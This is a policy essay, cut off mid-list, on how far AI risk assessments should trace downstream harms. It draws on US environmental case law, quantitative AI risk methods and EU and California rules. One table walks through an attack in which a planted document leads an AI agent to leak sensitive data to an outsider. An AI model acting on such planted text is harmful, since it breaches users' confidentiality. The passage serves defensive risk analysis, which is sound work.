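A barrier makes later harm less likely but doesn't make it smaller. If the harm beyond a barrier is a thousand times the harm in front of it, and the barrier fails one time in a hundred, most of the expected harm still lies beyond it. An analyst who stops at the barrier therefore can't say how reliable it needs to be. Chemical companies avoid this problem by setting their risk criteria in advance, but a company deploying an AI agent may have no such criteria.

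The failure can also disable the barrier. Suppose the payments company's rollback script runs through the same configuration system that the agent has just broken. The script may have worked in every test and still be useless when it is needed. A human reviewer may be no more independent if they see only the agent's own summary of the change. So assessors need to find out what would happen if the barrier failed, and whether the failure under study could disable it.

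### Effects that fade with distance

Many effects get weaker as they spread. Shops can draw on stock, households can draw on savings, and a supplier with 200 customers is hardly affected by one late payment. In physical systems, the weakening can be regular enough to calculate, as when wind dilutes a release of gas.

Still, an effect can fade for each person while the total grows, as in the earlier example of cancer deaths around a nuclear plant. If an outage costs each of 10,000 merchants $50, it may be that none of them complain, but together they have lost $500,000. Some effects also get stronger once they pass a threshold. A late payment that is a nuisance to most suppliers could bankrupt one that was already short of cash.

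In other cases, the main effect predictably happens further downstream. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, most of a project's climate impact often comes from activities upstream and downstream of it, such as flights from a new runway. An assessment that ended with the runway's construction would miss those flights.

Anyone who claims that effects fade should be able to say what absorbs them, and whether each person's loss shrinks or the total loss does.

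### Later effects that nobody can estimate

Uncertainty is probably the most persuasive reason for a careful analyst to stop. If the true figure could be a thousand times higher or lower than the estimate, reporting a number makes the estimate look more precise than it is, and someone with an interest in the outcome can pick whichever value in that range they like.

But a decision may need much less than a good estimate. In the earlier example, a human check on the agent's approvals cost c per year and prevented q stoppages, each of which did harm h₁ to the company and h₂ to the merchants. The check is worth having if

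h₂ > c/q − h₁

Suppose the check costs $300,000 a year and prevents two stoppages, each costing the company $100,000. Counting the merchants' losses then changes the decision only if they exceed $50,000 per stoppage. An analyst who estimates those losses at between $200,000 and $20 million can confidently recommend the check, even though the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. A range of $5,000 to $500,000 is just as wide in proportion, but it includes the $50,000 threshold, so it would not give a clear answer.

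The reviewer should ask how large the later effects would have to be to change the decision, and whether the analyst can rule out effects of that size. Leaving the effects out of the calculation has the same result as estimating them at zero, and zero is often one of the few values the analyst knows to be wrong.

### The cost of going further

Analysis takes time and money, and can delay something useful. More of it is worth paying for only if

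p × g > k

where p is the probability that the extra work changes the decision, g is the average benefit of the change when it does, and k is the cost of the work. Someone who has already decided correctly, or who can cheaply reverse a mistake, should often stop early.

In the uncertain case above, merchants' losses per stoppage could be anywhere from $5,000 to $500,000. Suppose a $20,000 survey has a 30% chance of finding that merchants lose $150,000 per stoppage, and otherwise finds losses too small to matter. At $150,000 per stoppage, the check would be worth $200,000 a year more than it costs, so the survey's expected value is about $60,000 in the first year alone.

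All of that benefit goes to the merchants, though. The company would spend $300,000 a year on the check to save itself $200,000, so if it counts only its own money, the survey has no value. Anyone told that further analysis "isn't worth it" should therefore ask whose costs and benefits were counted.

Assessors may also compare stopping only with the most expensive way of continuing, such as commissioning a survey. Phoning ten merchants might take an afternoon and could easily show whether the survey is worthwhile, though it would not produce a defensible estimate of total losses.

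### Legal limits on what an agency must describe

American judges have argued about several of these reasons under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and to publish an environmental impact statement when the effects could be significant. It doesn't forbid harmful projects. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026), a critical history of recent changes to the law, treats it as essentially a disclosure law. The cases below are therefore disputes about what an agency has to describe.

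The first case concerned Three Mile Island, a nuclear site in Pennsylvania where one reactor had a serious accident in March 1979 while its neighbour was shut down for refuelling. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered letting the undamaged reactor restart, a residents' group asked it to consider the psychological harm to people living nearby. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) that the commission didn't have to.

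The justices traced the chain from the restart to the risk of another accident, then to the residents' perception of that risk, and finally to damage to their health. They reasoned that NEPA requires a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the effect and a change in the physical environment, and that a risk has not yet happened in the physical world. They compared this requirement to proximate cause, the rule that stops people from being liable for every remote result of their actions. They also cited the cost to agencies, which would have had to acquire psychiatric expertise they had no other use for.

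Two footnotes narrow the decision. In one, the justices wrote that an effect too remote to justify damages in court isn't necessarily too remote to mention in an impact statement. In the other, they called the effects of an actual accident "an entirely different case", and noted that the commission had already considered those. A company therefore can't rely much on the decision to justify leaving out what would happen if its system failed.

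Lack of control became central in the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). The president intended to lift a ban on Mexican trucks operating in the United States, but Congress had blocked funds for processing their applications until a federal safety agency issued new rules. The agency's environmental assessment of those rules left out exhaust from the extra trucks. Although the trucks couldn't enter without the rules, the justices unanimously accepted the omission because the agency had no power to overrule the president and had to register any carrier that met the requirements.

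The justices also applied a "rule of reason", under which the scope of a study depends on how useful the information would be to the decision. An impact statement is meant to inform the agency and to inform the public so that people can take part in the decision. The justices thought neither purpose applied, because the agency could not act on the information or on anything the public said about it. That seems right about the agency but less convincing about the public, who could have taken the same information to the president. *The Supreme Court Decision To Let Mexican Trucks Roll* (Sachs, 2004) argued soon afterwards that the decision had weakened both NEPA and the Clean Air Act.

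### Seven County: the railway, the wells and the refineries

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the disputed effects were much larger. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway from the Uinta Basin, where companies extract waxy crude oil, to the national rail network. Trains could then take the oil to distant refineries, many on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses new railways, approved the line in December 2021. One member dissented, arguing that the line's environmental impacts outweighed its merits as transport (Railway Age, 2023).

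The Board's impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*. It did not cover in detail the extra drilling at one end of the journey or the extra refining at the other. Eagle County in neighbouring Colorado and several environmental groups sued the Board.

They won in August 2023 at the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. As the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains, the judges reasoned that the Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its benefits, and that this railway's undisputed purpose was to produce more oil. They held that the Board therefore had to consider the drilling and refining, and that its lack of power to prevent these effects did not excuse it from its duty to "identify and describe" them, in a passage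 quoted in Ballotpedia's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on May 29, 2025, with Justice Gorsuch not participating. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of five. Much of the opinion is about who should decide where a study stops. Kavanaugh wrote that setting a study's depth and breadth involves "fact-dependent, context-specific, and policy-laden choices", which courts should accept within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project it is reviewing. He also complained that long reviews had made building slower and more expensive, with the result, SCOTUSblog reports, that fewer projects are finished.

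The majority also had reasons for accepting this particular line: new wells and refineries would be separate projects, other people would decide whether to start them, and the Board had no authority over them. A separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation", even if it is foreseeable. The majority also expected other federal, state, local and tribal agencies to deal with the wells and refineries.

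The Climate Litigation Database's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* quotes the majority's examples of indirect effects that may belong in a study even when they occur far away: run-off that harms fish many miles downriver, and emissions that drift downwind and predictably pollute other areas. These effects differ from the refinery because they happen without anyone starting a new project. NEPA doesn't apply to a private company's risk assessment, but by loose analogy, a merchant's lost sales during an outage are more like the harm to fish than the refinery.

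Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result but gave a shorter argument. In their view, a court should first ask whether the agency could lawfully change or reject the project because of the effect. If so, the court should then ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily in treating the effect as too remote. Here the answer to the first question was no, because a railway generally has to carry any lawful freight its customers bring. The Board therefore could not reject the line because of what others would do with the oil. Sotomayor criticised the majority for relying so heavily on policy.

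The concurring justices and the D.C. Circuit both asked what the Board had the power to do, and gave opposite answers. The majority's approach can excuse an agency from considering effects even when it has the power to refuse a project because of them. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit required federal energy regulators to quantify emissions from the gas that a new pipeline would carry to power plants. *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) reports that the same court decided in September 2025 that Seven County had overridden this requirement. Under the concurring justices' test, regulators would have to consider those emissions if they could lawfully refuse the pipeline because of them, unless they reasonably found the emissions too remote.

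Critics object most strongly to the claim that someone else will deal with the omitted effects. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) calls this a myth. Most federal environmental laws control one source and one pollutant at a time, so every agency can do its job without anyone adding up the pollution that reaches a particular town. The paper also points out that the majority gave no evidence that other agencies would study the wells and refineries, and that Congress and the agencies may exempt more projects from review.

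Kranz and Perls found that the Interior Department was using the ruling within about a week. In its impact statement for expanding a coal mine in Montana, the department asserted that it didn't have to analyse the effects of burning the coal, partly because "the Department has no control" over that. Yet the department was deciding whether to allow the mine to expand.

Paterson complains that agencies used to study the effects their decision would cause, but will now choose what to study based on what they regulate. For example, a 2014 study of the proposed Keystone XL pipeline estimated that crude from Canadian tar sands produces about 17% more greenhouse gas per barrel, from extraction to use, than the average crude used in the United States. Under the new ruling, that analysis would have been optional.

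The Surface Transportation Board's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules in Favor of the STB on Major Construction Project* (2025) welcomed an end to reviews that were "unnecessarily hindering" construction. Kranz and Perls argue, however, that serious delays under NEPA are rare, and that understaffed agencies and overlapping standards often cause them. If they are right, narrower reviews will save less time than the Court's majority hoped.

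The ruling limits what judges can force an agency to write, but it doesn't define what a good study would contain. A post for the American College of Environmental Lawyers notes that agencies remain free to study more than the minimum. The railway is still possible. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit left the approval in place but sent the case back to the Board to deal with violations of other laws that the Supreme Court had not considered.

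### Effects left unmanaged and effects left undescribed

Lack of control over an effect is a sound reason for not acting on it. It is a reason for not describing the effect only if nobody else who might read the description could act on it either, which is a strong assumption for most risk assessments. The payments company can't make merchants resilient, but a merchant who learns that outages could last two days can buy a second card reader from a different provider.

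When another party is responsible for a downstream effect, the assessor has more reason to describe it, because leaving it out makes that party's duty harder to carry out. A railway can't prepare for a hazard that the train supplier never mentioned, and a merchant can't accept responsibility for an outage without knowing how long it might last.

A company that relies on a barrier can justify spending nothing on the effects beyond it. But the assessor still needs to describe those effects, at least roughly, because they determine how good the barrier has to be. When an effect is hard to estimate, the assessor can leave out the number and still describe the effect in a sentence. The company can sometimes act without an estimate, too. If a warning message to merchants costs almost nothing, the company can send one without knowing how much it will save.

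The remaining two reasons, that an effect fades and that describing it takes work, can sometimes justify leaving it out entirely. If an effect shrinks to almost nothing, in total as well as for each person, describing it only makes the report longer. And since chains of effects branch without end, no assessor could write even a sentence on every branch. The Supreme Court's worry about manageability deserves some sympathy, because few people will read 3,600 pages, and a long list of trivial effects can hide an important one. But the work involved is a poor excuse for leaving out a large effect that the assessor already knows about, since a sentence naming the effect, the people who would suffer it and the reason for stopping takes a few minutes to write.

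The Interior Department had already analysed some of the pollution from burning the Montana coal when the Seven County ruling came out. It left this analysis in the impact statement as "extraneous information", so readers can still see an effect that the department did not think it had to consider.

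## Choosing the stopping point for an AI system

Someone assessing a reactor or a railway can take the endpoint from an established procedure, but AI has no such procedure. Ziosi and colleagues list boundary-setting among the open problems in managing the risks of advanced AI. They use "boundary" mainly to mean which assets, processes and activities an organisation covers, and secondarily how far it follows an effect. The two are connected because a company that leaves a supplier's model out of scope is unlikely to trace that model's effects. They classify the problem as a mismatch with traditional risk management, which suggests that applying the existing standards more diligently won't solve it.

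There are five obvious places to stop. The table shows how far each would take an assessment of the payments agent.

| Stopping point | Last thing the assessment records | What the assessor must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model knows how to reconfigure a payment server | The hardest tasks the model can do |
| Output | The agent answers "approve" to a faulty change | How often it answers wrongly on realistic cases |
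| Action | Deployment software applies the change | What software and people do with the answers |
| Direct harm | Merchants lose sales | How often an action causes a loss, and how large the loss is |
| Effects on society | Suppliers go unpaid and public services can't collect fees | How losses spread and combine |

### What the model is capable of

A capability threshold is a level of performance at which a developer must take some precaution, such as restricting access. For example, a developer might require extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testers give the model hard tasks, try to get its best performance, and stop once they know whether it can do them. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies centre on such thresholds, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues,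 2025).

The main advantage of this approach is that a developer can run the tests before release, while it can still change its plans. A general-purpose model will have uses that nobody foresees, but they all draw on the same abilities, so one set of tests can cover many of them. As in STPA, the developer can also assume worst-case conditions in the outside world, so it doesn't have to predict who will misuse the model and against whom.

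But a threshold is only a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that it captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside factors, such as who the likely attackers are. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if anyone can download one but only vetted customers can use the other. It is also hard to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough without specifying the harm it should prevent. Murray and colleagues add that abilities that each look tolerable may be dangerous in combination.

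A reassuring test result is also weaker evidence than an alarming one. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers fail to get a model to break into a network, a more skilful tester might still succeed.

Ziosi and colleagues draw partly on *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who consider limits on risk itself more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check reliably. The paper therefore recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds in day-to-day decisions. American nuclear regulators similarly use core damage as a substitute for deaths. However, they could draw on detailed offsite studies of several real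 plants, which is much more evidence than AI developers have.

A capability threshold is poorly suited to the payments agent. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards of competence, where a system succeeds at something harmful, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something useful. Capability thresholds are designed for hazards of competence, but the payments company mostly faces hazards of incompetence. A more capable model would probably approve fewer faulty changes, but the company might also give it wider permissions, so that its rarer mistakes did more damage.

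### What the system outputs

An output test checks what the system does in realistic conditions and how often it makes mistakes. The payments company could show its agent 1,000 past changes and count the faulty ones it approves. For a filter that blocks harmful images, the tester would measure the share of harmful images that get through and the share of harmless ones that the filter blocks.

Safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) usually stop at the AI system's output, and so does much red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. This is a natural stopping point for a developer, because the output is the last thing the system produces by itself and the developer can easily repeat the tests for every new version. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that benchmarks provide useful numbers and that red teams find real weaknesses. But they object that narrow, controlled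 tests don't reveal the full range of behaviour in use, and that a higher benchmark score sometimes reflects greater general ability rather than better safety.

Khlaaf argues that methods designed for hardware failures suit AI poorly, because hardware often fails at random as it wears out, whereas software fails systematically. The same flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. The agent's measured error rate therefore can't be used in an FMEA in the same way as a transistor's failure rate. Suppose the agent wrongly approves two of the 1,000 test changes, and both are renewals of security certificates, the only two in the test. Its error rate is 0.2% in the test, but it could be close to 100% in the week when all the company's certificates expire. A second copy of the agent would be little use as a reviewer, since it would probably make the same mistake.

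Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an analyst can estimate a power grid's reliability by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. Its behaviour may also change with the next update. These are good reasons not to apply hardware reliability calculations to AI systems. They matter less for the earlier worksheet row on the payments agent, which traced the effects of a bad approval without using a failure rate.

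Stopping at outputs also hides how serious each error is, because a wrong "approve" looks the same whether the change alters the colour of a button or shuts down the platform.

### The action taken on the output

An assessor who stops at the action has to find out which outputs software carries out automatically, how often human reviewers overrule the system, and how quickly someone can undo a mistake. The assessment can then account for barriers such as human review. If a reviewer rejects a wrong approval, nothing happens, so an assessment that ended at the output would overstate the danger.

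An assessment that stops at the model could also understate the risk. *From Silos to Systems* describes an early-warning model for sepsis in premature babies. A hospital could audit the model for accuracy and fairness and find the results acceptable, but a clinician who trusted the alerts too much or misread one could still misdiagnose a baby. Testing the model alone would not reveal this danger, because it comes from the combination of an imperfect alert and the person reading it.

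The same study warns against assuming that a human stays in charge. If a hospital requires physicians to follow the alerts, the software in effect controls the physicians, even if the hospital calls it decision support. Likewise, the engineer who reviews the payments agent's approvals is a barrier only if they have the time and authority to refuse. A short trial may also be a poor guide to how well they will perform later. If they catch 90% of bad approvals at first but only 50% after months of seeing nothing wrong, five times as many get through.

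People who work in system safety tend to favour going at least this far, because safety depends on how the parts of a system interact. This stopping point also suits the organisation using the AI, which usually controls permissions, review and rollback. However, the organisation can't learn from a log of actions how much those actions matter. The log will show that a bad change went live at 10:02, but not how much harm the resulting stoppage caused.

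### Direct harm to people or property

Murray and colleagues extend their risk assessment to the damage so that they can make claims such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in annual losses". A decision-maker can compare such a claim with an agreed limit or with risks in other industries. They developed their six-step method on cyber attacks in which the attackers use AI.

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. The example lists in the paper give 560 combinations, which the analysts narrow down by asking what has happened before, what is plausible and where AI would help attackers most. The choice of risk area also guides the kind of harm and the unit they measure it in.
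2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, relying heavily on past incidents. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert, who objected to all three.
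4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. In practice these are mostly benchmarks, which are cheap and work across many models.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could do benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. This can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, so the team also experimented with language models playing the part of experts.
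6. Combine the answers. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to show how widely the results vary.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected annual damage = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the attempts per attacker per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and D is the average damage from a success. If an attack needs several steps, P is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have worked.

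Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would be $54 million a year. None of the three increases is more than 50%, but together they multiply the damage by 2.7.

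The fourth and fifth steps connect harm to capability. A developer that had agreed on a limit for annual damage could work backwards to the benchmark score at which a model would exceed that limit, and use that score as its capability threshold. This would supply much of the reasoning that critics find missing from existing thresholds, although it would depend heavily on expert opinion.

The losses the method counts depend on the first step. In the cyber work, Murray and colleagues count economic damage in US dollars and define the target as the entity that suffers harm. An analyst who took that definition literally would count a hospital's ransom payment and repair bill, but not the treatment its patients missed. The method would let the analyst choose a different unit at the start, such as deaths. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for bias, or for diffuse harms that cascade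 over time, such as labour market disruption.

Even within its own boundary, the current version of the method assigns no risk to routes to harm that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues also expect to underestimate the risk where a few enormous events cause most of the damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of possible outcomes. They recommend modelling such extremes separately.

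A payments company could adapt the calculation to mistakes an AI agent makes without any attacker. If the agent handles 20,000 changes a year and one in 10,000 leads to a stoppage, the company should expect two stoppages a year, and can multiply that by the losses each one causes the company and its merchants. This would be a new use of the method, which Murray and colleagues have tested in depth only on cyber attacks.

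### Effects on society

Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to go further. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods behind the three levels of nuclear analysis, to trace "risk pathways" from features of an AI system to the parts of the world it harms. Each pathway has six elements. The table applies them to the paper's worked example, in which an attacker plants a document in the information store an AI agent consults before answering.

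| Element | Meaning | Poisoned-document example |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | An ability, body of knowledge or form of access that starts the pathway | The agent can take in outside documents by itself |
| Source aspect-adjacent hazard | The danger that follows most directly from the source | An attacker can plant a misleading document |
| Intermediate step | A state along the way | The system processes the document and stores it |
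| Propagation operator | The mechanism that carries or changes the risk between steps | The agent recalls the planted text during a routine query and acts on it |
| Terminal aspect-adjacent hazard | The last dangerous event before the harm | The agent forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | The area of life in which the harm occurs | Individuals' privacy and security, through a breach of confidentiality |

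The terminal aspect is the closest thing in this framework to a terminal boundary. Assessors choose it from a list of areas covering individuals, society and the biosphere, and they can also start there and work backwards to the source. But choosing an area doesn't fully settle how far to go within it. "Societal infrastructure and institutions" could mean an hour without electricity or the collapse of a government. The worked example ends with harm to individuals, where many assessments of direct harm would also end.

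The propagation operators do more to extend an analysis to effects on society. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a medical AI system whose biased diagnoses do a little harm to many patients, and the harm builds up as more people use the system. Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group of patients gets worse care wherever they go. Medical practice then adapts to rely on the systems, and the result is a public health problem. In another of their chains, careless developers use AI to write insecure code, self-replicating scripts exploit it, and the same weaknesses spread across critical infrastructure. Law enforcement can't see what is happening, so attackers eventually coordinate and damage the wider economy.

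An assessment that followed one error to one victim would miss both chains. The later steps are hard to measure, and assessors mostly rely on structured expert judgement for them. The framework asks assessors to place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this roughness by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

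The accuracy of the estimate depends partly on how many steps the pathway has. If it has five uncertain steps and the assessor overestimates each probability threefold, the result is 243 times too high. The errors may partly cancel out, but not if all five come from the same pessimistic view of AI. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors may reach different figures, and they require written reasons for each estimate so that others can challenge it. Their spreadsheet tool was still in early user testing when they described it. For now, the framework seems more useful for finding what an assessment has left out than for calculating how much the omissions matter.

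### Small harms that add up

One argument for extending the assessment to effects on society is that an AI system can do great damage without any single severe failure. Suppose the payments agent never causes an outage, but its changes make the servers slightly less tolerant of slow connections, and one valid payment in 1,000 fails. If the platform handles 50 million payments a year and each failure costs a merchant $8 on average, merchants lose $400,000 a year. Two outages costing them $200,000 each would do the same damage, but those would trigger alarms and incident reports, whereas an $8 loss looks trivial on any severity scale. Wisakanto and colleagues include an "accumulation" operator for such harms.

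Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If the baseline rises with every release, each addition can look small while the total risk across the industry keeps growing.

A fairly good argument for stopping at direct harm is that small harms can be added up without following any of them further. An analyst who stops at merchants' losses will still find the $400,000 if they total the losses over a year instead of scoring each incident separately. The wider boundary becomes necessary when the combined harm has an effect that the individual harms don't. For example, if every payment company used the same model and it wrongly blocked the same group of customers, those customers would have no other company to use.

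The reply is right about losses that simply add up, but it depends on a count of events that nobody reports. Even the framework with the accumulation operator can understate these losses. Its report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group, so 20 minor scenarios still look minor unless an assessor writes another one for their combined effect.

### PHASE and its three case studies

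*From Silos to Systems* presents the process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems (PHASE), which keeps the steps of STPA. The paper applies PHASE to the sepsis warning model, to an automated insulin-dosing system that adjusts to each patient, and to image generators that artists use to draw video storyboards.

They drew boundaries around the processes of developing and using each system, not around the model. Developers could choose the data, the design and the measures of success, but they had little insight into what a model had learned, so a boundary around the model alone would have included few decisions that anyone could change. For the insulin system, they also drew a boundary around operation, because that is when the software sets the dose. For the image generators, "use of the platform" was too vague to show who could prevent a given harm, so they narrowed it to producing and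 sharing a particular storyboard, where the artist chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish.

The losses fell into three groups. Safety-critical losses included the death or injury of a baby or a diabetic patient. Performance-related losses included wasted time, lost money and damage to a physician's reputation. Sociotechnical losses affected patients' privacy, diabetic patients' comfort and autonomy, and artists' creativity. The image generators had no safety-critical losses, so a traditional safety analysis might have found nothing to assess.

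An assessment can include many kinds of losses and still set its terminal boundary close to the failure. The list for the sepsis model covers the babies, the efficient use of time, the physician's reputation and patients' privacy. It omits the antibiotic resistance that would result if false alarms led doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, although PHASE would have allowed someone to add that loss.

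The case studies show that one team could carry out the steps on three very different AI systems, but not that another team would draw the same boundaries or that the listed hazards are the ones that will eventually cause harm. The lead author carried out the analyses and developed the guideline from them, with review by the co-authors, checks against expert opinion and a later pilot with students. None of the three systems was an AI agent like the one the payments company uses. *From Silos to Systems* suggests having several analysts with different backgrounds apply the method and compare their lists, which would be a sensible next test.

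### A procedure for choosing

The best stopping point can differ between AI systems, and even between assessments of the same system. It depends on who will use the result, what they can change and who will assess the next stage, which an assessor can consider in that order.

1. Name the person who will use the result and the decision they have to make.
2. List what that person can change, and follow the effects to the first stage at which their options can be compared. Stop there if no plausible harm further on would reverse the choice.
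3. If harm further on might reverse it, find out who assesses the next stage. If a named party has accepted the job, stop and make sure the decision-maker receives that party's findings. Otherwise, go one stage further, even if only with a rough range, and return to step 2.

The developer of the model inside the payments agent has to decide whether to release the model, and can change its training, its safeguards and who has access. The developer probably doesn't know that a customer will let the model approve server changes. Its assessment of mistakes in customers' work can reasonably stop at the model's outputs, provided that customers have agreed to assess their own uses and the developer tells them about the errors it has found. But criminals might also use the model to attack strangers, and no customer will assess that risk, so the developer's assessment of misuse should extend as far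 as direct harm.

Inside the payments company, a technical team decides which kinds of change the agent may approve alone. The team can compare its options by how many bad changes would reach the servers, so it may end its assessment at the agent's action if the company's risk staff have agreed to work out what the resulting stoppages would cost.

The head of operations has to decide whether to pay for a human check on every approval. In the earlier example, the answer depended on whether merchants lost more than $50,000 per stoppage. Nobody else is estimating those losses, so the assessment has to include them. If even the low estimate is above $50,000, the assessor can stop at the merchants for this decision and mention the suppliers in a sentence, because suppliers' losses would only strengthen the case for the check.

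A different decision by the same person could need a wider boundary. Suppose the head of operations is choosing between the model that most other payment companies use and a less common one that makes slightly more mistakes. The popular model is the better choice if the assessment counts only the company's own stoppages and its merchants' losses. But if a flaw in that model stopped several companies at once, a merchant who had bought a second card reader from another provider could lose both, and public services might have no other way to collect fees. A financial regulator is better placed to assess this risk because it can ask all the companies which models they use. If no regulator is doing this, the payments company should at least make a rough estimate before it chooses.

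## What laws and developers' own rules leave out

The law or a developer's own rules may already have set a stopping point before an assessor chooses one. Laws in the European Union, California and New York define which AI risks companies have to assess, and the largest developers publish their own tests for which harms they track. These definitions act as terminal boundaries, because a company can comply fully without following any effect that falls outside them.

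To compare the definitions, suppose several payment companies use the same advanced AI model to approve changes to their servers, but a flaw in the model lets through one kind of faulty change. Over a year, the resulting stoppages cost 40,000 businesses $1.2 billion in lost sales, or $30,000 each on average. Nobody dies, but some of the businesses close.

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

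The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as "high-risk". The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

Paragraph 3 limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, added the limit in 2022 as one of the changes meant to make the requirements more feasible and less burdensome. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, kept the wording but postponed the duty until at least December 2027.

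The limit gives legal force to one of the usual reasons for stopping, lack of control. It's hard to say how much it leaves out. On a generous reading, it excludes almost nothing that a failure could cause, because a provider can nearly always make failures rarer through better design, which makes every later effect rarer too. On a narrower reading, a risk counts only if the provider can do something about that particular risk, so an effect that depends mainly on how a hospital staffs its wards would be excluded. A recital to the act, an explanatory paragraph that courts can use to interpret it, lists interactions with other systems and with the surrounding environment among the possible sources of risk, which seems to favour the generous reading.

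On either reading, a provider has to identify a risk before it can tell whether a different design would reduce it. The limit therefore narrows the duty to manage risks more than the duty to look for them.

A provider could also argue that risks nobody can reduce fall outside the whole article, and so don't count towards the remaining risk that it must judge acceptable. That would be odd, because these are the risks for which the decision to sell the system at all matters most. But a decision not to sell is neither a design choice nor technical information, so the wording gives the argument some support, though a court might well reject it.

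The merchants' losses would probably fall outside Article 9 anyway. An agent that approves changes to payment servers is unlikely to count as high-risk, and lost sales aren't an injury to anyone's health or safety. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, so a lawyer could argue that the losses harm fundamental rights.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

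Other parts of the AI Act require companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses that build on a model, and their customers). The impact must result from either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

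This definition reaches further downstream than any of the others. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars and doesn't require the harm to come from one incident. But if older and weaker models share the flaw in the payments example, the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out, however much damage the flaw did.

Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the code's examples include risks to economic security. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios, model how it could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would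 be.

A signatory therefore can't stop after measuring the model's capabilities, but the code doesn't specify how many steps a pathway should have. It requires methods that are at least state of the art. Methods for assessing effects on society are still rough, so that standard isn't demanding for them. The code treats speed, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal as features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, not as requirements, so a slow, reversible harm may still qualify.

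OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the European code and California's law. The framework estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. OpenAI is still developing an approach to manipulation, such as election interference, and believes that monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests beforehand. OpenAI may be right, but the framework has no comparable estimate for manipulation, which is one of the code's four compulsory risks.

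OpenAI describes the risks mostly as tiers of capability. For example, a model reaches the second tier for cyber attacks if it can automate an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. The tiers don't specify a number of victims or an amount of damage, so a reader can't tell from them how far OpenAI traced the downstream harm when it made its estimates.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

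California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to publish a framework for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk" if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law prescribes no particular standard for doing so. Developers only have to explain whether and how they do it, so what they assess depends largely on the definition of catastrophic risk.

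The text of that definition, published by Counsel Stack, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to harm meeting all of these conditions:

- The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or it amounts to over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
- It arises from a single incident.
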